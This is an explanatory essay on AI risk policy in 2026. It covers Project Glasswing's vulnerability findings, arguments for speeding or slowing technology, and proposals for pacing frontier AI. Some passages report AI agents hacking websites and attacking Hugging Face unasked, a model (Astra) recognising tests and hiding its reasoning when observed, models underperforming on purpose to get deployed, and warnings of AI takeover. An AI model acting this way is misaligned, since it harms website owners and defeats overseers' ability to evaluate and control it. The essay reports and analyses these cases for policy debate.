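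*AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests that about 30 percent of people working on existential risk should now focus on AI applications that reduce this risk, and that the share could later exceed half. It acknowledges that coordination tools could help a small clique take power or help someone make credible extortion threats. Faster applications might also speed up AI as a whole, though Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) regards some applications, such as automated negotiation, as peripheral to core AI progress.

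Automating safety research would bring the largest benefit if it worked. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think it could turn a problem that people have no hope of solving in time into one that needs only enough computing power. But somebody has to check the results, and Barnett and Scher point out that current methods cannot reliably tell a safely designed AI system from one with harmful goals. If people cannot tell which proposals work, most of the extra research that automation produces would be wasted. Automation should do better in computer security, where a flaw is usually much easier to confirm.

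### Project Glasswing

In April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic kept it from the public and gave defenders early access through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic lists the launch partners as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software could also use the model on their own code and on open-source code.

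The purpose was to gain time, because Anthropic expected similar capabilities to spread before long, possibly to people who would not use them safely. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, the company had not trained Mythos on security tasks, and the model's skill at them came from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. Other companies that train strong coding models may therefore produce the same skill unintentionally.

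Participants agreed to use the model for defence. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. Usage was priced at $25 per million tokens (short pieces of text) of input and $125 per million of output. In June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to the original 50 or so (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports that the new members came from more than 15 countries.

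By then the first partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity in their own code. Anthropic publishes a running count of the flaws it has reported to the people who maintain open-source projects. Openwall (2026), which runs a mailing list for security specialists, quoted the count for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) gives the count for 2 November.

| Flaws in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
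|---|---|---|
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws patched | 6.1% | 12.4% |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of reported flaws without a patch tripled, even though the share with a patch doubled. If the two counts cover the same kinds of finding, maintainers received between six and seven new reports for every patch they completed over those months. The reports cover only some of what the models found. Anthropic listed 37,966 possible flaws in November. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94 percent of those they reviewed. Anthropic sent more than 3,000 of its reports directly to maintainers and warns that these may include false alarms.

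Some published repair rates look worse because they are calculated from a larger total. VulnCheck, a security company, calculated five months into the project that maintainers had fixed 0.8 percent of all findings and that only 9.8 percent had reached a maintainer. Its total appears to include thousands of unconfirmed findings. The Cloud Security Alliance also put the repair rate in May below 1 percent of all discoveries, apparently by comparing the 97 open-source patches with the 10,000 flaws that partners had found in their own code. But by any of these measures, people were finding flaws much faster than they were fixing them.

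AI had made flaws easier to find, but people still had to check reports, design patches and release them. Open-source maintainers were already struggling with many poor AI-generated bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down. An organisation with its own engineers can move faster. According to the technology blog devtake, Mozilla fixed 271 flaws that Mythos had found in a single release of its Firefox browser in April. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt had warned that obstacles outside AI would limit some applications, and the budget for Glasswing did little to address the reliance on people to check and fix flaws. Anthropic offered 25 times as much in usage credits as it donated to open-source security organisations, though participants could also use the credits to help write patches.

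A patch protects people only after they install it. By convention, researchers publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it, or about 45 days after a patch appears if that comes sooner, so that users can update before attackers learn the details. Anthropic notes that published flaws therefore lag behind what its models can find. The convention depends on maintainers patching flaws in time. With more than 4,000 reported flaws still unpatched, publishing every one on schedule would show attackers flaws they could still exploit.

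Outsiders have had to take much of this on trust. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, a post on his blog Schneier on Security, the security expert Bruce Schneier objected to the secrecy and found it suspicious that almost nothing had been patched. Anthropic now publishes a hash, a kind of coded fingerprint, for each finding it has reported or plans to report. When it releases the details, anyone can check them against the hash to confirm that Anthropic did not invent or alter the finding afterwards. Until then, outsiders cannot judge whether the flaw is serious. Schneier also denies that Mythos finds flaws better than other models. If he is right, attackers may already have had comparable tools in April, and the head start was smaller than Anthropic claimed.

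### Who controls access

Project Glasswing puts defence first, but it is hardly decentralised. Anthropic decides who counts as a defender, and most of its launch partners were already among the largest technology firms. Access may also depend on nationality. According to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide, only American organisations could get the later model Mythos 5.1 as of September 2026, either after vetting by Anthropic or, for life scientists, through a programme run with the US government. A hospital in another country may run the same vulnerable software but be unable to ask for the same help.

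People without access to the model can still benefit from it. When a maintainer fixes a flaw in a widely used open-source program, everyone who installs the update is safer, including a hospital without access. Software written for a single organisation doesn't benefit in this way unless someone with access examines it. Releasing the model to everyone on the first day would have given it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and most defenders need weeks or months to repair the flaws they find. A temporary restriction is easier to justify if the work done under it produces public repairs and if access widens as those repairs are completed.

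Meanwhile the company's own security matters a great deal, because it holds a growing store of unfixed flaws that would be valuable to a criminal or an intelligence agency. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* reported that, before the launch, a misconfigured publishing system had exposed a draft Anthropic blog post warning that coming models would far outpace defenders.

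In *d/acc*, Buterin suggests a legal principle that could apply here. Developers would be free to give up control of what they build, but those who keep control would have to use part of it for public purposes. For example, a company that restricts a powerful model might have to reserve some access for hospitals, small software projects and foreign defenders, and pay people to write the patches.

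## The case for moving faster overall

Accelerationists want technology as a whole to move faster, not only the protective kind. They think slow progress leaves people ill, poor and exposed to dangers they could have escaped. They differ in why they want speed and in what limits on it they would accept.

### Andreessen and Crawford

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm a16z backs technology companies, argues in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that growth can come only from more people, more natural resources or better technology. He reasons that populations in rich countries are shrinking and resource use has limits, so lasting growth has to come from technology. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that innovators keep about 2 percent of the economic value of their inventions and the rest goes to society. On that estimate, delay mostly hurts the public. But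 the estimate covers only benefits, and inventors may also pay for only a small share of any harm their inventions cause.

Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology caused. His examples include the Green Revolution for starvation, electric light for darkness and vaccines for pandemics. Humanity survived each of these problems until the solution arrived, sometimes after thousands of years. The examples are good evidence that technology eventually solves problems, but poor evidence that it will do so in time when a problem could kill everyone.

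Jason Crawford, a writer on the history of technology, wants faster progress too, but he counts safety as part of it. In *Towards a philosophy of safety*, a draft essay he posted for comment, he points out that a century ago new drugs went on sale with little or no testing. Today's trials delay drugs and cost money, but Crawford regards better testing as a form of pharmaceutical progress.

Crawford also thinks progress is fragile. In an exchange with the magazine editor Clara Collier, *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), he explains that most inventive periods in history were short and that the Industrial Revolution was the first that kept going. By contrast, he says, effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, tend to see progress as almost unstoppable. If Crawford is right, a long pause might end a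 line of work for good, whereas Bostrom's completion conjecture implies that a pause would only delay it by some years.

### Deaths and dangers that delay prolongs

Andreessen claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and calls the deaths that AI could have prevented a form of murder. His examples include car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire. The argument behind the rhetoric is that people die while a technology that could save them is delayed. If a treatment would save 500,000 people a year, a two-year delay means a million more deaths. These deaths are easy to overlook because nobody can identify the patients whom the delayed treatment would have saved.

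The argument assumes that a slowdown would delay the treatment and that going faster kills nobody. Fortune (2023) questioned both assumptions, asking whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives AI might end. The question about medicine became harder to dismiss in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that the AI industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Researchers can use general-purpose AI models in medicine, so a broad slowdown would probably delay far more treatments than a ban on one kind of pathogen experiment would.

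Whether moving faster saves more lives than it risks depends on how many deaths a delay would cause and how much it would reduce the danger. Suppose a two-year delay leads to a million extra deaths in a world of 8 billion people. It still saves lives on average if it lowers the chance of everyone dying by more than 1 in 8,000. If AI would instead prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths that occur each year, that threshold rises to 1.5 percentage points. The argument for speed is therefore strong against delays that do little for safety, but ruling out delay in general requires an estimate of the danger. Bostrom discussed this trade-off in a 2026 paper on timing.

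Spending money to speed up progress also has an opportunity cost. Collier estimates that the best charities for the global poor save a life for about every $3,000 they receive, so a $3 million research grant would have to do more good than saving a thousand people now to be the better use of the money. She thinks progress will probably make future lives much better, but calls spending on it a bet at the expense of some of the poorest people alive.

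A related argument is that existing dangers persist until somebody develops the means to end them. A comment on Crawford's draft quotes the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who warned that making it more expensive to try new things may leave old hazards in place. For example, each year without antiviral drugs that work against many viruses is another year of exposure to new pandemics. Faster progress reduces this state risk if the new technology removes the danger without adding a comparable one. This applies fairly well to famine and natural epidemics, but not to nuclear war, a danger that technology created and eight decades of further progress have not removed.

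### Learning from accidents

Wildavsky held that people become safer by making mistakes and correcting them. He criticised what he called "trial without error", the demand that people know how something will turn out before they try it, because anyone who followed it strictly could do nothing. On his view, restricting the use of a technology would make it more dangerous in the long run, because people would have fewer chances to learn from trying it.

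Commercial jets are a good example. Three de Havilland Comets, the first commercial jets, crashed in the first year. Nielsen writes that the Comet never really recovered, but that other manufacturers paid close attention and quickly learned to build much safer aircraft. He calls this a safety loop. Passengers bear the risk themselves and everyone can see a crash, so manufacturers have to make aircraft safe to sell them.

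Regulators as well as the market helped make aviation safer. Crawford notes that the US Federal Aviation Administration encourages people to report safety incidents anonymously and may punish violations less severely if someone reports them. Collier also cites aviation as an industry that benefited from competent regulators. Part of the lesson for other technologies is the value of institutions that collect and share information about failures, and a manufacturer in a hurry may not want to pay for them.

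The loop fails in Nielsen's other example, the refrigerator. Early refrigerators used ammonia, and manufacturers switched to chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer for the household. But CFCs turned out to destroy the ozone layer, which protects everyone. Customers couldn't trace any of that damage to their own refrigerators, so they had no reason to demand different ones. Nielsen expects markets to supply safety badly when harm falls on third parties, takes a long time to appear, is spread thinly over many people or is hard to measure. Markets may also fail to make products safe when the harm to customers is visible. He thinks the public treats carmakers far more leniently than aircraft makers, and that cars are much more dangerous as a result.

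The accident also has to leave somebody able to learn from it. A Comet crash killed the people on board, but other manufacturers could study it and change their designs. One reply to the quotations from Wildavsky was that nobody can learn or recover from a mistake that ends humanity. Crawford accepts much of this. He says that safety has mostly come after people died, and that engineers should anticipate more dangers as technologies become more powerful. He also sees that this is hard. Nobody at first guessed that X-rays were harmful, and doctors overprescribed antibiotics even though Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin's effect on bacteria, had predicted that bacteria could become resistant to it.

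AI has already had accidents that people can see and survive. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026), OpenAI's AI agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government portal, and other laboratories then reported similar incidents. Developers can learn from these cases. But the victims were the website owners, not OpenAI's customers, so the pressure to fix the problem has to come largely from governments, the press or the AI companies themselves.

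### Wealth as protection

Richer societies can afford more safety. Andreessen argues that markets create the wealth that pays for basic research, welfare and national defence. Crawford argues more broadly that general capabilities protect people even from dangers nobody has foreseen. Strong materials and plentiful energy help against storms, abundant food helps against famine, and a cure for cancer would help if some new product turned out to cause cancer.

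Relying on wealth for protection has an advantage over differential technological development, which requires somebody to predict which technologies will be dangerous. But it assumes that people spend enough of their wealth on protection. Nielsen compares collective safety to a public good, which benefits people whether or not they pay for it. Markets usually supply too little of such goods. Wealth also pays for dangerous research. Wealth is most useful against shocks that leave most of the economy standing, because a country can then send food, doctors and builders where they are needed. A catastrophe that hits every country at once may destroy the wealth needed for recovery.

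Money also does little good if something else causes the delay. One commenter on Crawford's draft claims that Covid vaccines could have been available by spring 2020, and blames the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for the lost time. The commenter offers no evidence for that date, but people who want faster progress often make this complaint, and they make a similar one about nuclear power.

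### Restrictions that outlast their reasons

In 1973 President Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear power plants in the United States by 2000. The country never built them. Andreessen blames the precautionary principle, under which, in its strong form, nobody should use a technology until someone has shown it is safe. He thinks the failure to build nuclear power on a large scale was perhaps the most catastrophic mistake Western society has made in his lifetime, because fission could have supplied almost unlimited energy without carbon emissions.

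Collier is more sympathetic to caution than Andreessen, but she agrees that the United States made a terrible mistake by overregulating nuclear power. She thinks the fear behind the regulation grew from reasonable worries about nuclear weapons and fallout from weapons tests. She warns that people who raise the alarm about a real risk cannot control how strongly others react. Officials also have a reason to keep restrictions, because the public blames them when a drug they approved does harm, but rarely when patients die for lack of a drug they held back.

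The argument assumes that the restriction no longer does enough good to outweigh its harm, and this is disputed even for nuclear power. A commenter on Crawford's draft observed that heavy international regulation had slowed both nuclear power and the spread of nuclear weapons. Another doubted that weapons would have spread much faster without it. Neither gave evidence. The harm is also hard to measure. Nielsen points out that opposition made development so expensive that engineers left many possible nuclear technologies unexplored, so nobody knows how good they would have been.

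Other restrictions remain because the reasons for them still hold. Companies introduced leaded petrol, asbestos and CFCs with little oversight, and few people now want them back. Nielsen suggests that growth may have slowed after about 1970 partly because societies were building institutions to manage such risks. On this view, some of the slowdown that Crawford wants to reverse came from efforts that made people safer. Collingridge's argument also applies here, because a harmful technology can become as hard to remove as an outdated rule.

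This objection applies less to a restriction with a clear end. Crawford accepts narrow or temporary bans. His example of a temporary one is from 1975, when scientists held back certain genetic engineering experiments until a conference at Asilomar in California had worked out safety procedures. The scientists knew what had to happen before work could resume, while the opponents of nuclear power had no agreed end point.

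### Staying ahead of rivals

Andreessen also warns that democracies with weak technology lose to autocratic rivals. In 2026 this became the US government's main argument against slowing AI. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Donald Trump sees AI as a contest with China and light regulation as the way to keep the lead. The day after Amodei called for a slowdown, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to *While Obama urges Democrats to make AI a campaign issue* (2026). He added that winning would help deal with the risks.

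In a television interview in November, Trump said that he didn't mind guardrails but opposed rules that would put the United States in "a deep second position", according to Financial Express' *China has no guardrails*. He also claimed that China had no guardrails, although Garekar reports that China is pursuing its own rules for AI. Later that month, Trump said that he and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, had agreed on some joint guardrails, but he gave no details, according to Los Angeles Times' *Trump says he'll penalize U.S. companies that build data centers* (2026).

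This argument supports keeping a lead, which does not necessarily require moving faster, because a government can also slow the other side. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* reports that the United States moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced AI chips in several countries days before Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed regulation that would stifle AI. He has also threatened to penalise American companies that build data centres abroad.

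If everyone speeds up, a lead may become less useful. Suppose American developers are a year ahead of Chinese developers and both double their pace. The Chinese developers then need only six months to reach the point where the Americans are today. If the Americans had hoped to use their lead to make their systems safe, they have half as long.

The strategic argument is most persuasive when the main danger is what a hostile government would do with the technology. It assumes that rivals cannot quickly copy or steal the leader's work, and that the leader will use its advantage responsibly. The argument is much weaker when the main danger is an accident, because a system that its developers cannot control is dangerous in any country. Rivalry also makes it harder for either side to slow down alone, even if both would prefer to slow down.

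### Common ground with differential development

Crawford agrees with advocates of differential technological development that people can steer technology. He told Collier that society should choose what to build, rather than treat progress as a single thing to speed up or slow down. He supports faster vaccine development, monitoring of wastewater for new diseases, and security checks on orders for synthetic DNA. He would also ban certain experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, because the risk is large and the benefit small.

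Sometimes the two camps want the same device for different reasons. Far-UVC lamps kill germs in the air with ultraviolet light. Effective altruists value them mainly as a defence against a future pandemic, perhaps an engineered one, while people in Crawford's movement also want to get rid of ordinary respiratory infections, which keep many people off work. A funder can pay for a study without deciding which reason is better.

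Bostrom began from the difficulty of stopping dangerous technologies, whereas Crawford begins from the fact that most risky technologies are also very valuable, so people want safe versions of them and would lose a great deal if they were prevented. Crawford doubts that anyone can reliably tell in advance which technologies will do more harm than good, and he considers Bostrom's old ranking of nanotechnology and AI a good example of the difficulty. He also complains that he hears more praise for differential development in the abstract than detailed analysis of particular fields. Without that analysis, he thinks, differential development soon turns into a general demand to slow down or stop.

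Other accelerationists leave less room for steering. In his manifesto, Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "risk management" among the names of a campaign against technology. He also honours Guillaume Verdon, who writes as Beff Jezos and speaks for effective accelerationism, or e/acc. In a16z crypto's podcast debate *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, Verdon defended pushing progress forward as quickly as possible against Buterin's more careful defensive acceleration.

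Crawford wants AI developers to test models thoroughly before release and monitor them afterwards. He opposes both a new government agency with the power to approve models and licences for AI chips or large training runs. His approach would avoid creating a regulator that never approves anything, which he fears has happened with nuclear power. It would also let the company that profits from a release make the final decision about it, even when most of the people at risk are not its customers.

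## The case for slowing the most dangerous developments

People who want to slow the most dangerous developments think that leaving release decisions to AI companies, as Crawford would, offers too little protection against an irreversible mistake. They would slow only a few kinds of work, much as scientists did before the Asilomar conference. In 2026 the argument was mostly about AI, especially AI systems that help build their successors.

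### Restraint, safety research and risk evaluation

In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, names three abilities needed to develop advanced AI safely. They are safety progress (learning to build the next level of capability safely), risk evaluation (tracking and forecasting how dangerous that level would be) and capability restraint (holding development back when safety requires it). Each ability depends on the others. For example, risk evaluation is of little use if developers cannot stop, and restraint only postpones the danger if nobody makes safety progress in the meantime.

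The basic argument for restraint is that safety work takes time. Suppose researchers need eighteen months to learn how to control the next generation of AI systems but have only six because of competition. Developers will then build systems that they cannot control. Carlsmith considers it very important that AI systems can do some of the safety research, but the time available still matters. He complains that opponents of restraint often fail to address this argument. They can deny that such a situation could arise, but if they admit that it could, they have no plan for surviving it.

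Carlsmith argues especially for "building the brakes", meaning the ability to slow AI development if evidence of danger gets stronger. He accepts that slowing down would postpone the benefits of safe superintelligence. He is fairly pessimistic about domestic regulation and even more pessimistic about international agreements. But the most advanced AI needs enormous amounts of computing power, and the chips come from a very specific supply chain, so governments have something they can control.

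In July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government in an open letter to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI development. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, counted more than 1,100 signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and other companies. The signatories were worried about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems, which then do the same.

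In August, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress examined the evidence for this worry in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* They found that AI models were quickly getting better at the software engineering that AI research requires, and probably at choosing experiments. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had made a simple forecast in which AI does over 99 percent of AI research tasks by 2032. But Fist and Khan thought it unclear how much automation was speeding up progress. Limited computing power or diminishing returns to research might hold capabilities growth to its previous rate.

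METR had more evidence in November, because Anthropic had let METR's researchers review internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WSOC-TV. The researchers believed that help from AI explained much of the speedup.

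### From conditional pacing to an international halt

Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast the most advanced AI systems improve, without stopping all AI development. Fist, Khan and colleagues make the mildest proposal in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*. For now, the government would only specify the point at which automated AI research would pose severe risks. If companies passed that point, the government would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to work that makes automation safer or spreads the benefits of existing AI.

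Fist and colleagues are not sure that the benefits of pacing outweigh its drawbacks, so they look for preparations that would be worthwhile even if automated research turned out to be harmless. For example, governments could fund technology that lets rival countries check each other's AI development, or make society better able to recover from disruption. Fist and colleagues also want to avoid rules that put careful companies and countries at a disadvantage.

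In September, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development now, but not stopping it. He gave two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because of recursive self-improvement. And in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, although nobody had asked them to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over much of the internet. He proposed that companies let in independent evaluators, that democratic governments and companies agree on limits, and that the United States seek coordination with China.

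On 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and audits, and give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. The law would also limit the speed of recursive self-improvement and block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety and security. He still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Hours later, OpenAI's leaders proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

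Paul Christiano, who helped to invent a standard method of training chatbots from human feedback, is more alarmed. He sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. In his Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of AI taking control of events on Earth within three years. He would put the chance of a takeover at about even if developers built AI in the fastest and easiest way, though he stressed that any such number is a subjective opinion.

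His estimates of the risk have also risen quickly. In September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4 percent within a year and 15 percent within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026). By November he thought the risk over the next year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. He cited, among other things, a Center for AI Safety test made up of freelance jobs that take a person about ten hours. AI systems had done less than 2 percent of the jobs acceptably a year earlier, and around 40 percent by the time of the lectures.

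Paul Christiano thinks developers should probably slow down now, because they may be unable to do so later. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reports his argument that if a company built a very powerful system and held it back for safety, somebody would probably steal the system or the techniques behind it. The company would then be competing with the thief and would find it very hard to wait. Christiano would use a slowdown to improve security, governance and risk management until developers could practically slow down at a more dangerous stage.

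The AI Futures Project, a research group known for its forecasts of rapid AI progress, goes further. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, writes that the United States should pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused and seemed determined to build superintelligence regardless, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down.

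Lifland offers two models for the agreement. The first is the group's own Plan A, under which the United States and China would jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* compares the plan's politics to a fairy tale, but agrees that existing AI could drive years of growth during the pause. The second is a draft treaty of November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett and Scher work. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips to enforce the limit and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer. The draft sets no end date for the halt, which would last until development could proceed safely.

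### Waiting periods, computing caps and safety thresholds

Under a waiting period, a company that finishes a significantly more capable model could not immediately use it to improve the next one. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days at first, which an expert agency could extend considerably. Meanwhile, the company's staff could continue their research with older models while evaluators study the new one. When the period ends, the staff could use the new model too. Amodei wants a rule like this because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to write code that filters data, and he sees no reason to stop them, but he thinks it would be dangerous to let a model build its successor without human involvement or understanding.

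A waiting period delays progress by less than its own length, because research continues with the older model. Suppose the older model makes research twice as fast as people working alone, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 60-day wait, the company does as much research with the older model as it would have done in 40 days with the new one, so it loses 20 days. In general, a wait of *w* days delays research by *w*(1 − *a*/*b*) days, where *a* and *b* are the speeds of research with the older and new models. If the new model made research ten times as fast as people working alone, the delay would be 48 days. The rule therefore slows companies most when a new model speeds up research most relative to the older one.

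Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. The rule exempts work on safety, security and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend), according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post. For two weeks, the newest model can therefore help with protective research but not with making future models more capable, which is differential technological development within a single company.

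The exemption requires Anthropic to decide which projects qualify, but some research belongs in both categories. For example, the training method that Christiano helped invent came from work on getting AI systems to do what people want, and it also made chatbots much more useful.

A second mechanism is a cap on computing power. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, describes a limit on how much computing power a company may use to train a single model, with governments raising the limit slowly. The AI Futures Project favours a cap on the computing power used for AI research and development. A company that reached this cap would have to choose which experiments to run, but it could use its remaining chips to serve customers. Inspectors can count chips more easily than they can judge how dangerous a model is.

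But companies keep finding ways to do more with the same chips. Rodriguez compares the cap to a limit on the fuel a car can use, which works until engineers build a more efficient engine. If efficiency doubled every year, a fixed cap would allow four times as much effective computing after two years. To keep effective computing constant, regulators would have to measure efficiency and lower the cap as it rose.

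Under capability thresholds, regulators specify a dangerous ability, such as finding unknown flaws in software that billions of people use, and an evaluator tests for it. A company whose model has the ability must stop making the model more powerful until it can show that the model will stay under control. Rodriguez likes that the delay lasts only as long as the problem, so a company may wait years if the problem is hard but hardly at all if it can already prove its model is safe.

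That assumes the evidence is reliable, and Rodriguez thinks current tests are not good enough. Models sometimes recognise that they are being tested, and researchers have caught some performing badly on purpose so that developers would still deploy them. The check also comes only after the dangerous model exists and could be stolen. The AI Futures Project prefers caps on computing power for now, and Lifland expects disputes over which models to block, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He still wants the government to be able to block a model, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the public's risks against their own gains.

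### How much delay these rules would produce

The AI Futures Project used a model of AI progress to estimate the effect of these rules. In its forecasts, a 60-to-90-day waiting period delays the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The second delay is longer, probably because more generations of models go through the waiting period before that point. If a developer kept to Anthropic's 14 days throughout the period of rapid self-improvement, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks respectively.

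Lifland says the estimates for the longer wait rest on generous assumptions. They assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, whereas Amodei would apply it only to models with significantly greater capabilities. Developers might also release improvements in different steps, for instance many small ones that each stay below the threshold. The figures are medians of wide distributions, so the actual delay could be much shorter or longer. They also depend on how much AI speeds up AI research in the model, which Fist and Khan found uncertain.

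Even if the medians are right, they fall well short of what Amodei says he wants. In September he wrote that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers used it well. His proposed waiting period would provide less than six months at most, unless the agency extended it or other rules added to it. Lifland considers the proposal a good first step but would make the wait longer.

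Postponing the start of training has much less effect. In November Anthropic delayed the pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of its training, by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though it thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The company's other research continues in the meantime, including smaller experiments, according to UA.News, and the company can apply what it learns from them to the large training run.

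### The company pauses of 2026

In February Anthropic dropped a pledge to stop training if its models' capabilities far outstripped safety research. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive said the promise made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic can still choose to stop, but outsiders can no longer hold it to a rule it made before it knew how much it would lose by stopping.

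In August OpenAI found that its new model Astra was extremely good at hacking, and it delayed its biggest training run for a few weeks to tighten security and run more tests. Rodriguez reports that Astra recognised about half of the tests as tests, and wrote down much less of its reasoning when it learned that somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The delay had not settled the question, and nothing required OpenAI to wait until it was settled. In Carlsmith's terms, this was a failure of risk evaluation as much as of restraint.

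Anthropic's November delay did not follow a particular incident. Amodei said he wanted to hold the company to a higher standard and would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. According to UA.News, Anthropic moved dozens of engineers from capability work to compliance, safety, monitoring and safeguards, with more than 100 other employees to follow. It also fixed over 18,000 internal vulnerabilities and now trains sensitive models on isolated computers. If these changes last, they may do more for safety than the two or three days of delay.

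Tech Trenches points out that the products kept shipping. Anthropic released new models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It had, however, kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and Amodei estimated that the company gave up much of a several-month lead. That wait was longer than the one in November, but it applied only to release. Withholding a model limits what outsiders can do with it, but the company can still use it for research.

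### Progress that builds up during a delay

A slowdown could make later progress more abrupt. While companies hold back, manufacturers keep making chips and researchers keep finding better methods. This unused progress is called an overhang. Carlsmith lists it among the ways restraint could do harm, because society would meet years of built-up progress without having adapted to any of it. If the available computing power doubled every year while a cap held training at today's level for three years, a company could train a model with eight times as much computing power as soon as the cap ended.

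Governments can make the jump smaller by raising the cap gradually. If they allowed 50 percent more computing power each year, companies would be using about 3.4 times today's level after three years, and ending the cap would multiply that by about 2.4 instead of 8. This helps only if governments keep control of how the cap ends. If a treaty collapsed during a crisis, the cap would end all at once, probably when the parties trusted one another least.

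A cap on research also need not leave chips idle. Under the approach Fist and colleagues favour, companies would put more effort into spreading existing AI, which would give people time to get used to it. They could still move the chips back to research as soon as the cap ended. Waiting periods create a much smaller overhang, since each model can be used for research after two or three months.

Even with a sudden jump, the powerful model in the example arrives no earlier than it would have without the cap. But the jump removes the chance to learn from the models in between. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models of that time could hardly act or deceive, so studying them to learn about dangerous AI would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. He considers current models much more informative. If he is right, a delay does more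 good now than it would have then, but during a very long delay researchers will eventually run out of new things to learn from the same models.

### Rivals who keep going

A company that slows down alone may fall behind. The OpenAI researcher Leo Gao, who signed the July letter, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Automated research would make the problem worse. Rodriguez argues that if a rival's AI can do several months of today's research in one month, a company that pauses for a month loses several months of progress. A law that covers every American company would remove this obstacle within the United States, but it would not bind companies in China.

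ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* questions the common assumption that Chinese companies would keep going at the same speed. Chinese models are about six to seven months behind American ones. Chinese companies learn a great deal from the American frontier, partly through distillation, which means training a model on the output of a better one. They also buy training data more cheaply once it is no longer new, and copy methods that others have shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help they would be 13 to 14 months behind. Chinese companies would therefore have less to copy if American companies produced fewer advances.

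A cap that halved American AI computing power would reduce the American lead over China but not eliminate it, judging by an Institute for Progress estimate reported by ChinaTalk. The leading American companies have about 16 times as much AI computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months before any copying. Sixteen times is four doublings, so if each doubling adds the same amount of time, the cap would shorten the lead by a little over three months, to just under ten. If Chinese companies then recovered half of the lead by copying, as the institute estimates they do now, the cap would shrink the real gap from about six and a half months to about five.

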